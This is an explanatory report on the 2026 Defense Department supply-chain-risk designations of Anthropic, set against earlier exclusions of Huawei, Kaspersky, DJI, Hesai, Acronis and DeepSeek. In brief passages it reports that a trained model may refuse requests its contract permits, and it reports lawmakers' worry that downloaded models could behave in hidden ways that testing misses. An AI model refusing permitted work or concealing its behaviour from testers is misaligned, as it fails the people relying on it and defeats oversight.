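# Government blacklisting of domestic AI companies as security risks

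## What it means to blacklist a supplier

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, a supply chain risk. In procurement law, this is the danger that someone could sabotage, subvert or manipulate a product the government relies on. Until then, the best-known targets of such measures had been foreign companies. The Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, made two designations under separate statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one in August, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the other in place in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's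 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

Journalists called all of this blacklisting, but they did not always mean the same thing by it. In the first days of the dispute, Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* reported that the label would end Anthropic's $200 million defense contract and force anyone seeking military business to cut ties with the company. Seven months later, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) used the word more narrowly, to mean a bar from military contracts.

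### Three acts under one word

A government can stop buying from a firm. Under exclusion, it also forbids its contractors to use the firm's products in government work, so the firm can no longer supply the government directly or through others. Under a secondary boycott, it orders its contractors to stop all business with the firm, including business unrelated to the government.

A department that declines to buy a product or lets a contract lapse because it dislikes the price, quality or terms does not ordinarily have to prove anything about the vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but still described the Department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It cited a 1940 Supreme Court case, *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.*, for the Department's broad authority over whom it contracts with. Anthropic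 did not contest the point, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help move the Department off Claude if officials wanted a different vendor. However, procurement law generally requires competition, and the Constitution restricts the use of government business to punish speech, which is why the same court held even the President's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology unlawful.

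The government has to do more to justify excluding a supplier because exclusion overrides another company's choice. A company that builds software for the military normally chooses whose components to use. Exclusion takes away that choice through an official finding about the excluded firm, which other customers will hear about. Congress therefore requires, in both statutes used against Anthropic, a written determination that the step is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under the statute that the D.C. Circuit reviewed, an agency may then bar the supplier from its own contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work.

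A department has good reason to want a power of this kind, because malicious code does the same damage inside a contractor's product as it does when its author sells it to the military directly, and refusing direct purchases doesn't control what contractors install. The Department's lawyers made this argument about Anthropic in California. The court answered that the Department had never raised this concern in its own risk memorandum, and that the ordinary rules for firms barred from contracting already prohibit most subcontracts with them above $45,000. The second answer may be weaker than it looks, because the rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, and some commercial AI models might well qualify.

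A secondary boycott covers transactions in which the government takes no part, so the government cannot impose one through its rights as a customer and needs legal authority from elsewhere. On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), three lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, told clients in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that this went beyond Section 3252, the defense procurement statute they expected the Defense Department to invoke, because the statute covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that the order had no statutory basis and asked the California court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it literally.

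The court took the order at face value, partly because the Department could use the mildest measure, declining to give new contracts, to enforce the harshest, the boycott. The Department may choose its contractors freely, so it could quietly turn away companies that kept dealing with Anthropic without citing a statute. Mortlock and colleagues had likewise warned that officials could enforce the order informally. An order without legal authority can therefore still change what companies do, at least for a while, if those companies depend on the goodwill of the office that issued it.

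Contractors reacted differently. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, reported that Lockheed Martin would follow the President's and the Department's direction and look to other providers. Microsoft's lawyers studied the formal designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Amodei similarly read the designation as covering Claude only where customers used the model as a "direct part of" their military contracts. By April, the trade publication MeriTalk was similarly describing the label as a block on the use of Anthropic's models in defense contracts.

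### How a ban travels down the chain

The firm that signs a contract with the government is the prime contractor. It buys part of what it needs from subcontractors, who have suppliers of their own. Each level of this chain is known in procurement rules as a tier. The government has a contract only with the prime contractor. To bind anyone further down, it writes a term into that contract and relies on the prime contractor to repeat the term in its own purchase orders. Contractors call these terms flow-down clauses.

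Crowley, a maritime company with a government services arm, issued purchase terms for work under one federal contract (Crowley, 2024). The terms treat the seller as the "first-tier" subcontractor and apply the federal clauses to it with the word "Buyer" substituted for "Government", so the seller owes Crowley the obligations that Crowley owes the government under those clauses.

Model contract text published by the Department of Energy (2026) shows how a ban on a named supplier works in federal contracts. It covers orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), the law behind the designation that survived in Washington, though these orders can apply to many agencies at once. By submitting an offer, a bidder represents that it does not propose to provide or use anything from a prohibited source, and the text defines a source as a supplier "at any tier". The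 bidder must first make a reasonable inquiry, which means checking the information it already has and does not require an audit. A bidder can therefore sign in good faith without knowing which AI model is in a subcontractor's software. If it knows of a prohibited product, it must disclose who made it, what it does and whether alternatives exist. The contracting officer can then seek a waiver or pick another bidder.

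Bans can reach existing contracts too. The Federal Register rule that introduced the standard clause for these orders in December 2023 gave contracting officers six months to add it to existing contracts under which agencies place repeated orders. The Department moved faster with Anthropic. On March 5, 2026, its chief information officer instructed officials to write the restriction "into all current and future contracts" with defense industry partners and to remove Anthropic's products from the Department's own systems within 180 days. At the State Department, which was acting on the President's order, an internal message called for staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

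An exclusion's scope also depends on the kind of computer system involved. A national security system is one used for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking related to national security, command of military forces, weapons, or other work critical to a military or intelligence mission. The definition in *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of the general federal purchasing rules, includes systems that a contractor runs for an agency. It excludes routine administrative applications such as payroll and logistics, unless the system must stay classified at all times. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) uses the same definition for the "covered systems" of Section 3252, so an exclusion under that statute applies only to purchases for those systems. Section 4713 of FASCSA covers information technology more broadly,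 including all types of cloud computing.

Under the Department's rules, equipment that a contractor operates counts as the agency's information technology if the contract requires the contractor to use it, or requires its use to a significant extent in doing the work. Equipment that the contractor acquires incidentally does not count. On that reading, Section 3252 would probably not cover an AI coding assistant that a contractor's engineers chose for themselves. Section 4713 is less clear on this point because its list of covered articles also includes software and services with "embedded or incidental" information technology.

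### How an AI model reaches a government user

The government can end up using an AI developer's model without buying anything from the developer. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can host the model and let customers use it over a network. An integrator can build the model into a tool for a particular job and sell the finished product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Defense contractors also supplied products that contained Claude or that they had made with its help. Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it provided the model to the Department or to a prime contractor, and cloud providers and the Department tested each new model before approving it for use. Anthropic also signed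 a direct agreement with the Department in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Cancelling that agreement would not by itself have removed Claude from anything the contractors had built.

The developer's own terms pass along the same chain in the other direction. They include a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. The version that the Department's platform partners accepted allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department wanted a clause permitting all lawful uses instead, and the dispute started when Anthropic refused to drop those two prohibitions. An integrator can be bound by both a government clause and a developer policy that conflicts with it.

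A usage policy restricts a customer only by contract. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Department and could not directly see what the Department did with Claude. But a developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model may then refuse them even if the contract permits them. The D.C. Circuit gave considerable weight to such refusals when it upheld the second designation.

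### An invented case

Suppose a small American company, Tolk, trains a translation model. An integrator, Brandt, builds the model into a program that translates intercepted radio messages and sells the program to a military command. The model runs in the data center of a large cloud provider that has its own defense contracts. Brandt also sells hospitals a version that translates patient records. Tolk's usage policy forbids using a translation to select a target unless a human linguist has checked it. The command calls this rule unacceptable, and Tolk will not remove it.

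If the Department stops buying from Tolk, Tolk loses its direct sales to the Department, but very little changes at the command. The command's contract is with Brandt, and the intercepts still pass through Tolk's model. To remove the model entirely, officials would have to ask Brandt for a different component in the next contract or choose another integrator, and do the same wherever else the model is used.

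Brandt's program translates intercepts for the command, which is intelligence work, so the program is part of a national security system and Section 3252 could apply. If the Department excluded Tolk, Brandt would have to replace Tolk's model in the command's version, even if its engineers thought the replacement was worse. Brandt could still sell the hospital version unchanged, and the cloud provider could still host Tolk's model for civilian customers. If the command used the program only for unclassified personnel forms, Section 3252 would not apply, though Section 4713 might. In either case, the Department would first have to find that Tolk posed a risk of sabotage or manipulation as the statute defines it. The two courts in Anthropic's case disagreed on whether a dispute over contract terms can support such a finding.

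Under a secondary boycott, Brandt would have to remove Tolk's model from the hospital version as well or give up its military work. The cloud provider would also have to choose between Tolk and the Department. The Department's business is probably worth far more to it, so Tolk could lose the computers its model runs on, and then its civilian customers. The boycott would add little protection for the command's intercepts, because exclusion would already have removed the model from the command's system.

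## How the United States has excluded foreign technology firms

Hegseth's order that military contractors drop Anthropic altogether had a partial precedent. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications maker, even if their government work doesn't involve that equipment. But that ban was a statute that named the Chinese firms it covered. In most of the well-known exclusions before 2026, either Congress named the company or an agency put it on a list meant for foreign firms.

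### Bans that name the company

The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and its smaller rival ZTE threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounted this history in a joint report with the House's China committee on Chinese AI models. The two chairmen expect the models to be much harder to trace than radio equipment.

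Congress's main response in procurement law was Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act, the annual defense policy law. It restricts federal purchases of telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also restricts purchases of video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from three other Chinese firms, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, for public safety, guarding government buildings or similar security purposes. The restrictions apply even if an agency hasn't found that a particular router or camera is dangerous. The defense secretary can add other companies that the secretary reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government.

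Since August 2019, Section 889 has barred agencies from buying the equipment or any system that has it as a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, it has also barred them from contracting with companies that use such equipment or systems, even outside government work. A software firm can therefore lose its eligibility because an overseas office uses a Huawei router, even if nothing it sells the government contains a Huawei part. Section 889 is still narrower than what Hegseth announced. It concerns the use of equipment, so a contractor can still sell its own products to Huawei, and the purchasing rules apply the 2020 ban to prime contractors but not to their subcontractors.

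The five named companies have no procedure for getting off the list, and only Congress can remove them. Agency heads could grant contractors one-time waivers in the first two years, and the Director of National Intelligence can still grant them, but a waiver helps the customer and does not take Huawei off the list. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States* (2020).

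A federal agency and then Congress barred the government from using products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 90 days to start removing the company's products. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer's files, and officials feared that Russian intelligence could use that access with or without Kaspersky's cooperation. The department let Kaspersky respond in writing and made its decision final in December. Within days the President signed a defense act that barred every federal agency from using Kaspersky products starting in October 2018.

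Kaspersky challenged both measures and lost both cases in the D.C. Circuit in November 2018. The court held that Congress had acted to protect government computers, not to punish the company, even though the law named it. It also held that Kaspersky had no standing to challenge the directive, because the law would keep its products off government computers even if the court struck the directive down.

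The Commerce Department went further in June 2024, banning Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to anyone in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates at the end of September. The power the department used covers information technology from firms that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, so it would not apply to an ordinary American developer.

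### The list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act requires the defense secretary to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The list continues a process that began in 1999 under an earlier law, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). A company qualifies if it has certain ties to the Chinese military or particular Chinese state bodies, or contributes to China's defense industry through what the statute calls military-civil fusion.

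These ties can be fairly loose. Since an amendment took effect in December 2024, the Department has had to publish its reason for each entry, and the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) contains the first full set of reasons. Its one-sentence reason for listing Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, is that the company is indirectly affiliated with the Chinese military. JA Solar, which makes solar panels, is listed because it holds two government titles for promising manufacturers, "Little Giant" and "Single Champion". Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime, which all develop AI models, are listed for their affiliations with state bodies. The Department doesn't have to find that anyone could use a company's products for sabotage. It can also list a Chinese group's subsidiary that is incorporated in America, as it did with Cirrus,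 a Minnesota aircraft maker that appears under its Chinese state-owned parent.

For a long time the listing mostly damaged a firm's reputation. The ban on direct defense contracts with listed companies took effect only on June 30, 2026, and Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expected it to have little immediate impact given the companies involved. A ban on buying their goods and services through other suppliers is due a year later. Listed firms also can't get procurement contracts or grants from the Department of Homeland Security, or certain grants and loans from the Department of Energy.

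A company can ask the Department to reconsider by presenting evidence that the listing was wrong or that circumstances have changed. The Department also revises the list at least once a year, and in June 2026 it removed ten entities. Those removals may be less significant than they seem, because at least three of the ten belong to shipping and oil groups whose parent companies are still listed.

### What the listed companies won in court

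Judges have questioned these listings more than they have questioned Congress's own bans. The first company to win in court was Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker. The Department listed it under the earlier law in January 2021, when an executive order barred Americans from investing in listed companies. In March, Rudolph Contreras, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the measure with a preliminary injunction. The Department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. Contreras found that this evidence did not show the affiliation with the Chinese military that the statute required. He also doubted that national security was really at stake, because the Department had not used the power for nearly two decades. The Department dropped the listing in May.

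A company in Xiaomi's position would probably find it harder to challenge its listing now. The 2024 amendment made some Chinese government honors, including the "Single Champion" title, sufficient grounds for listing a company. A court can still review whether the company holds the title, but it can no longer reject the listing on the grounds that the title proves nothing.

Two rulings from August 2026 show which questions remain open. In the first, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Circuit Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for a D.C. Circuit panel that ruled mostly against DJI, the Chinese drone maker. DJI argued that it should have had notice before the Department listed it. To claim a constitutional right to notice, a company must show, beyond damage to its reputation, either that the government has formally barred it from some contracts or that the stigma has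 largely driven it out of its trade. DJI argued only the second, and the court noted that the company was still the market leader after years on the list.

DJI won on one point. The Department had to explain how DJI contributes to China's defense industry, but it redacted all of the explanation except the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding anyway, using reasons from other parts of the file and the government's briefs. Garcia wrote that courts may judge an agency only on the reasons it gave, and sent the question back so the trial judge could review the classified version. DJI may well lose again after that review.

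Four days later Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, won by making an argument DJI had left out, that the law makes listed companies ineligible for certain government contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that because of this ineligibility, the Department should have shown Hesai the unclassified material it meant to use and let the company respond before making the listing final. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted.

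The government objected that advance warning would let companies hide their ties to Beijing, for example by moving assets into new firms. The court accepted that a specific need for secrecy or speed can justify acting before giving warning, but saw none here, since Hesai was publicly traded and had already been on the list once. The government also argued that the error was harmless because Hesai had not shown what evidence it would have offered. The judges replied that they could not know what a response might have changed, because Hesai never had the chance to make one.

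But the court left the listing in place while the Department repeats the process. It followed its earlier cases on foreign terrorist organizations, in which it had found the same error but let the designations stand for reasons of foreign policy and national security. Another reason was that the Department had listed Hesai again in June, so striking down the old listing would have changed little. Both companies were still on the list when Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026) described the two wins later that month.

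The right that Hesai won isn't specific to foreign companies. The court based it partly on older cases about American contractors, including a dairy company that lost its military business after officials decided it lacked integrity. A domestic firm formally barred from government contracts could make the same argument, and it might get the same remedy, remaining barred while officials hear its side.

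### Export and equipment lists

News reports about blacklisting often mention two other lists, neither of which bans procurement. Under the Commerce Department's Entity List, American companies need a license to export many goods and technologies to a listed firm. A committee of several departments adds a firm by majority vote if it has reasonable cause to believe that the firm acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, and removes one only by unanimous vote. Huawei has been on the list since May 2019.

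Decisions about this list can also depend on diplomacy. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing.

The Federal Communications Commission no longer authorizes new devices from companies on its Covered List. Radios, cameras and similar devices cannot be sold in the United States without that authorization. The commission can add a company only on a finding by Congress or a national security agency, and it removes the entry if that finding is withdrawn. The list includes Kaspersky and all five companies named in Section 889. In December 2025 the government extended restrictions of this kind to new foreign-made drones in general. The House Homeland Security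 Committee complained that DJI's drones were already everywhere by then.

### The first published order under FASCSA

FASCSA, one of the two laws later used against Anthropic, lets three officials order agencies to exclude a supplier and remove its products. The Secretary of Homeland Security issues these orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Congress passed the law in 2018, but no order became public until September 2025. That order was against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and backup software.

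The Director of National Intelligence issued the order. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) explained that it forbids the intelligence agencies to buy or use Acronis products and requires them to remove those they already have, including from the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. Contractors may not supply Acronis products to these agencies or to any other agency that has adopted the order, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). In response to the order, the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing programs for the whole government, announced on September 18 that it had removed Acronis products.

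Published accounts date the order to either September 15 or September 18. Its entry in the government's contractor database, reproduced in Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025), lists July 11 as the order's active date, September 15 as the entry's creation date, and no end date. The order was therefore probably in force for two months before most contractors could have known about it. Contractors must check the database for new orders at least every three months, according to the law firm Wiley's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security*.

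The order gives no reason for the exclusion, as the National Law Review noted, so the public cannot judge whether the government's case was good. Acronis could have petitioned the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice. Officials used FASCSA against Acronis, a company from a friendly country, before they used it against Anthropic.

### DeepSeek

The restrictions on DeepSeek extended most of these methods to AI within two years. States acted first, and by February 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia had banned DeepSeek from government devices. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Virginia's ban also covered contractors working on state equipment and anyone on the state's wireless networks.

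In December 2025 Congress named DeepSeek in the defense authorization act for 2026. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (AGORA) gives the Department of Defense 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from any company that High Flyer funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20 percent. Contractors may not use any of this AI on defense contracts. The law firm Freshfields compared the provision to Section 889 and warned contractors that they would have to look into who owns an AI developer.

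Unlike Section 889, Section 1532 applies only to AI that a contractor uses in its defense work, so a company can use DeepSeek's models for its commercial customers and still sell to the military. The automatic ban covers only DeepSeek and High Flyer. For other developers that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that appear on certain US government lists, the act only requires the secretary to consider a ban. The secretary can waive any of these prohibitions case by case for research, testing, military operations or critical missions.

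A separate provision, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* (AGORA), requires standards for removing the DeepSeek "application", or any successor application or service, from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Section 1532, by contrast, covers any AI that DeepSeek developed. An agency that ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers, without the company's app, could perhaps argue that Section 6604 did not apply.

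Restrictions reached civilian agencies last, under FASCSA. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) described an order from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin dated July 24, 2026, which the department did not publish until October 20. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. They can ask for exceptions, and their national security systems are exempt. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) noted that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

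According to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, the notice cited DeepSeek's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could access company systems and sensitive American data as reasons for the ban. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry responded that Beijing opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security. The concern about servers is reasonable for people who use DeepSeek's own app. It is much weaker for an American company that downloads the model and runs it in the United States, but the order also covers products built that way.

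### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the models' trained numerical values so that anyone can download, run and adapt them. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released a report on how American companies use such models. They had started the inquiry in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

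Chinese AI models are difficult to exclude because American companies can use them without buying anything from their developers. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Procurement bans normally target suppliers, but here there is no sale to forbid or invoice to check. Section 1532 avoids this problem by covering models based on who developed them rather than who sold them, but that works only if contractors can identify the developer.

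The House Homeland Security Committee considers Chinese AI models a worse problem than Huawei. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, where it still behaves as its original developer trained it to but shows no sign of where it came from. The committees accepted that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. They still worry that the model itself may behave differently from American models in ways that ordinary tests miss. That is harder to check than a server's location, and the same worry could apply to any developer's model, including an American one.

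*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure among the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen also want an AI bill of materials (a record of the models inside a product) and an American program to build open-weight models, because they say no American developer yet offers the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The ban would make federal contractors more dependent on American AI developers at a time when the Department of Defense was excluding one of the largest.

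### The comparison with Huawei

The government excluded Huawei mainly through Section 889, and restricted its business further through the Entity List, the Covered List and the lists of Chinese military companies. None of these measures requires the finding of supply chain risk that Section 3252 does, and there is no public record of the Department designating Huawei under Section 3252. The comparison to Huawei that much of the press made when the Department designated Anthropic was therefore imprecise. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) described the label as one previously given only to companies from adversary nations, and gave Huawei as its example.

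The comparison exaggerates the legal effect of the Department's action against Anthropic. Under Section 889, a contractor can lose its eligibility because of equipment in its commercial offices, which Section 3252 doesn't cover. But the comparison also makes the action look more ordinary than it was, because Anthropic appears to be the first company of any nationality that the Department has publicly named under Section 3252.

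Quartz wrote that the label had never been used against an American company, and no public evidence contradicts that. But the Department could have used the power on an American supplier without telling anyone outside the government. Congress first gave the Department a version of this power in 2011, and the law lets officials limit what they disclose about its use, so a company could lose a contract without learning why.

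## Why the targets have mostly been foreign

Almost every company that the government publicly excluded on supply chain grounds before 2026 was foreign or belonged to a foreign group. This has four plausible explanations. Congress was worried about foreign spies when it wrote the laws. Foreign governments can secretly order their companies to help them, while Washington has other ways to control American ones. American companies also have stronger constitutional rights and more allies at home.

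### What worried Congress

The Senate report on the 2010 bill that became Section 3252 said "the globalization of the information technology industry" had made military systems vulnerable to attack. It warned that suppliers might introduce counterfeit or malicious code. Two years later, the Department of Defense's instruction for carrying out the law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited both documents when it ruled for Anthropic.

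The history of FASCSA is similar. *Brief of Petitioner* (Mongan, Dunbar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main filing in the appeals court, quoted a 2018 Senate report that warned of "hostile nation states and other bad actors". The report's recent examples were Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE.

These documents are better evidence of what Congress feared than of what it ruled out. Both descriptions of the enemy end with a catch-all, "other hostile elements" in one and "other bad actors" in the other. The laws are broader still. Section 3252 covers what "an adversary" may do, without the word "foreign", and Section 4713 covers what "any person" may do. Congress knew how to write a narrower law, because in 2018, the year it passed FASCSA, it also passed Section 889, which names five Chinese companies.

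Legal commentators disagree with the appeals court about how much the history should count. Lawfare, a national security law publication, argued that Congress built Section 3252 for foreign threats and not "to punish a domestic company over a contract dispute". After the September ruling, Frazier (2026) objected in another Lawfare article, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of their decision when Congress's words pointed to different threats. He accepted that legislative history does not settle a case by itself.

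The 2010 report's concern about globalization was also partly about where components come from, regardless of who owns the company selling them. An American contractor can unknowingly deliver a counterfeit Chinese chip. In 2012 Senate investigators reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the defense supply chain, and some of the parts had ended up in aircraft from large American contractors. So the original concern extended to American suppliers, who might let in bad parts through carelessness rather than malice.

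### Control over companies

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. A Chinese supplier that received a request for help under this law could not legally warn its American customers and would have little hope of challenging it in court.

Huawei disputed this reading. In 2018 it gave the Federal Communications Commission an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law did not let the authorities force manufacturers to install back doors. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording of the statutes mattered little because they do not effectively constrain the Chinese state. If Clarke is right, the 2017 law is less important than American officials often suggest,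 since Beijing could already pressure companies without it. The House intelligence committee had warned about Huawei and ZTE five years before the law was passed.

Federal officials have many more ways to deal with an American supplier than with a foreign one. They can subpoena its records, prosecute its employees for sabotage, sue it for breach of contract and inspect its premises as a condition of classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret facility clearance. In February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Department might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defense, to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions. The President then threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help while agencies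 phased out its products. Such threats would mean much less to a company whose staff and computers are in China.

The US government can also compel American companies in secret, for example through surveillance orders that forbid them from telling their customers. The Pentagon has little reason to mind, because the orders come from its own government, but other governments do. In 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker. If control is what matters, each government would mostly blacklist companies that answer to its rivals, and this is roughly what happens.

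This is probably the best of the four explanations, because it also explains why Congress worried about foreign suppliers in the first place. It fits Acronis less well, since Switzerland is not a rival of the United States. Mongan and colleagues called Acronis "Russian-backed", which would fit. But they had an interest in making the only earlier public target under FASCSA look as different from Anthropic as possible, and the published order includes no reason.

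### Constitutional rights

Foreign companies are also easier to exclude because some of them cannot claim constitutional protection. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, because foreigners outside US territory cannot invoke the Constitution. The California court suggested that this explains why Section 3252 does not provide the advance notice and hearing that a contractor normally gets before suspension or debarment. Congress presumably expected most targets to be foreigners with no right to a hearing.

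Domestic companies can demand a chance to object before the government blacklists them, under the same doctrine that Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker, used in its lawsuit. The doctrine goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court case about a Wisconsin police chief who posted notices in liquor stores forbidding sales to a particular woman. The Court ruled that she should have had a chance to object first.

Many foreign technology companies have American subsidiaries or property, and courts have been fairly generous to them. Hesai is Chinese, though it sued together with an American subsidiary. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit applied similar rules to Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the President had ordered to give up four wind farm companies in Oregon. Section 4713 also requires notice and 30 days to respond for any company, whatever its nationality, unless officials invoke an emergency. A month's delay and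 some extra paperwork would hardly stop officials who believed an American supplier was dangerous.

The larger difference may be over speech. An American company that has argued with officials in public may well have a claim of retaliation, which a Chinese camera maker usually lacks because the government seldom excludes it for its opinions. The California court accepted such a claim from Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit rejected one, reasoning that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. The Department acted despite the prospect of legal challenges and gave no advance notice under either statute.

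### Allies and competitors

A domestic company has employees who vote, customers who depend on it and influential investors. Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least 10 percent of Anthropic, according to Mongan and colleagues' disclosure, and both sell cloud services to the Department. Members of Congress would find it harder to vote to ban such a company than to ban Hikvision.

In the appeals court, 15 briefs from outside groups backed Anthropic and one backed the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, civil liberties groups, conservative business owners, Catholic theologians, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected when the company lost. Law360's *Catholic Scholars,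 Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* listed Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, among those urging the full court to rehear the case.

However, nearly all of this support came after the designation, so it is better evidence of the decision's negative consequences than of why officials had avoided such decisions before. Foreign suppliers had American customers too. Rural carriers depended on Huawei equipment, and Congress paid them to replace it rather than exempting it.

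Industrial policy may also matter, since a ban on foreign equipment sends business to American manufacturers. But excluding one American company can also send business to its American competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the breakdown in talks, OpenAI announced a contract with the Department, according to Northeastern Global News' *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*. When a market has several strong domestic suppliers, the government can drop one without turning to foreign technology.

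Officials can also exclude a company for domestic political reasons. In his order, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", a complaint officials do not make about Huawei. Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management, told Northeastern Global News that the government might be using its supply chain powers as leverage in negotiations with American businesses. If so, a domestic company is a more useful target than a foreign one, because its competitors are negotiating with the same officials and will notice how it is treated.

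### When the American supplier is the risk

Domestic suppliers can do as much damage as foreign ones. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the updates, and the attackers then broke into nine federal agencies. Orion was the sort of product that the supply chain laws describe, since an outsider had secretly altered it to spy on government systems, and a definition that covers "any person" doesn't require the saboteur to be the supplier.

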